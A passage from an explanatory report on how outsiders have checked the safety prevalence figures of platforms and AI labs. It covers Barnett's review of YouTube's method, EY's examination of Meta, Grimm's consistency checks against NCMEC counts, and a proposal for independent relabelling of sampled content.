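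Taking severity into account also changes where a company puts its effort, as intended. In 2025, Meta concentrated its automated searches on illegal and high-severity content and relied more on users to report the rest. Bullying's share of views on Facebook then rose slightly, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%. Meta attributed the rise to a burst of sharing in March, so it is weak evidence that the new priorities made bullying worse.

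### Who can check the figures

Outsiders have checked platforms' safety figures in several ways, and each check left a large gap.

Google paid Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, to review YouTube's method. In *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (2021), he judged it "thoroughly sensible and statistically sound". YouTube sorts views into five groups, four by risk score and one for videos without a score. Each day, it recalculates how many views to sample from each group, using the previous 90 days' results. Barnett suggested also looking at shorter periods, since a 90-day average is slow to reflect a sudden change.

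The claimed precision is believable. In Barnett's simulation of a day with 4,000 sampled views, the estimate typically varied by 0.054 percentage points. Averaging 91 such days gives a margin of error of:

> 1.96 × 0.054 ÷ √91 ≈ 0.011 percentage points

YouTube published a margin of 0.010. Barnett did not have the underlying data or code, and did not evaluate the risk scores or the quality of the human reviews. Barnett judged labelling errors unlikely to be common, based on the procedures YouTube described, but even rare errors could account for much of YouTube's recent rate, as an earlier section showed.

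Meta hired the accounting firm EY to examine its figures for the last quarter of 2021. EY concluded that Meta had designed its controls suitably and calculated the figures according to its own criteria. EY gave no assurance about Meta's rules or whether reviewers had labelled posts correctly. It also gave no opinion on the appendix that explains the method, where Meta says that at least two people label each sampled item and a third settles disagreements. The examination covered only one quarter, years before Meta retrained its reviewers and began using AI to measure prevalence.

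Grimm, who worked at Facebook as an engineer but not on moderation, doubts that EY looked very deeply, because the published documents don't list the specific controls it tested. Grimm's own checks needed only public data. One compared the number of reports that platforms said they had sent to NCMEC with the number NCMEC said it had received. The other compared old figures in successive versions of a platform's data files. Of 16 platforms, only eight published enough for either check, and four passed:

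| Platform | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Google and YouTube | Passed | Within 0.7% of NCMEC's count |
| Reddit | Passed | Identical counts |
| Snap | Passed | Within 0.1%, for a single year |
| Pinterest | Failed | 2,684 reports in 2021 against NCMEC's 2,283 |
| Facebook and Instagram | Failed | About 4% of old figures changed each quarter from late 2021 to the end of 2022 |
| TikTok | Failed | More than 900 inconsistent rows across three comparisons |

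Revising an old figure can be an honest correction, so a failure here does not prove deceit. Meta's unexplained changes nearly stopped in early 2023, shortly before the EU named Facebook and Instagram as platforms subject to its strictest rules. Grimm suspects the coming regulation caused this, which would mean the prospect of scrutiny improved the data.

Matching counts show only that two organisations recorded the same reports. They do not measure abuse that the platform never found, and Grimm notes that not even Meta publishes the prevalence of child abuse material. AI laboratories' failure rates are even harder to check this way, because no second organisation receives a copy of each violation.

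A laboratory can also publish a forecast before it releases a model, as OpenAI has done with Deployment Simulation. Committing to a number in advance makes it harder to pick a flattering metric afterwards. But OpenAI makes the forecast, samples the traffic and runs the grader itself. If the grader misses half of all violations both before and after release, the forecast can match the measured rate exactly while the true rate is twice as high. A forecast also can't be tested if the company changes its method before the results arrive, which happened with GPT-5.5.

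None of these checks had outsiders relabel a random sample of what users saw. Suppose a company labels 100,000 views and finds 100 violations. Outside reviewers could recheck those 100 in a day, which would expose false alarms. Checking for missed violations would take more work. If the reviewers relabelled 3,000 of the other views and found no violations, the missed rate could still be as high as 0.1% by the rule of three, which equals the published prevalence. Lowering that limit to 0.01% would take 30,000 views, or about eight days' work at the 4,000 views a day in Barnett's simulation. For private chatbot conversations, the reviewers would also need users' consent or strict confidentiality rules.
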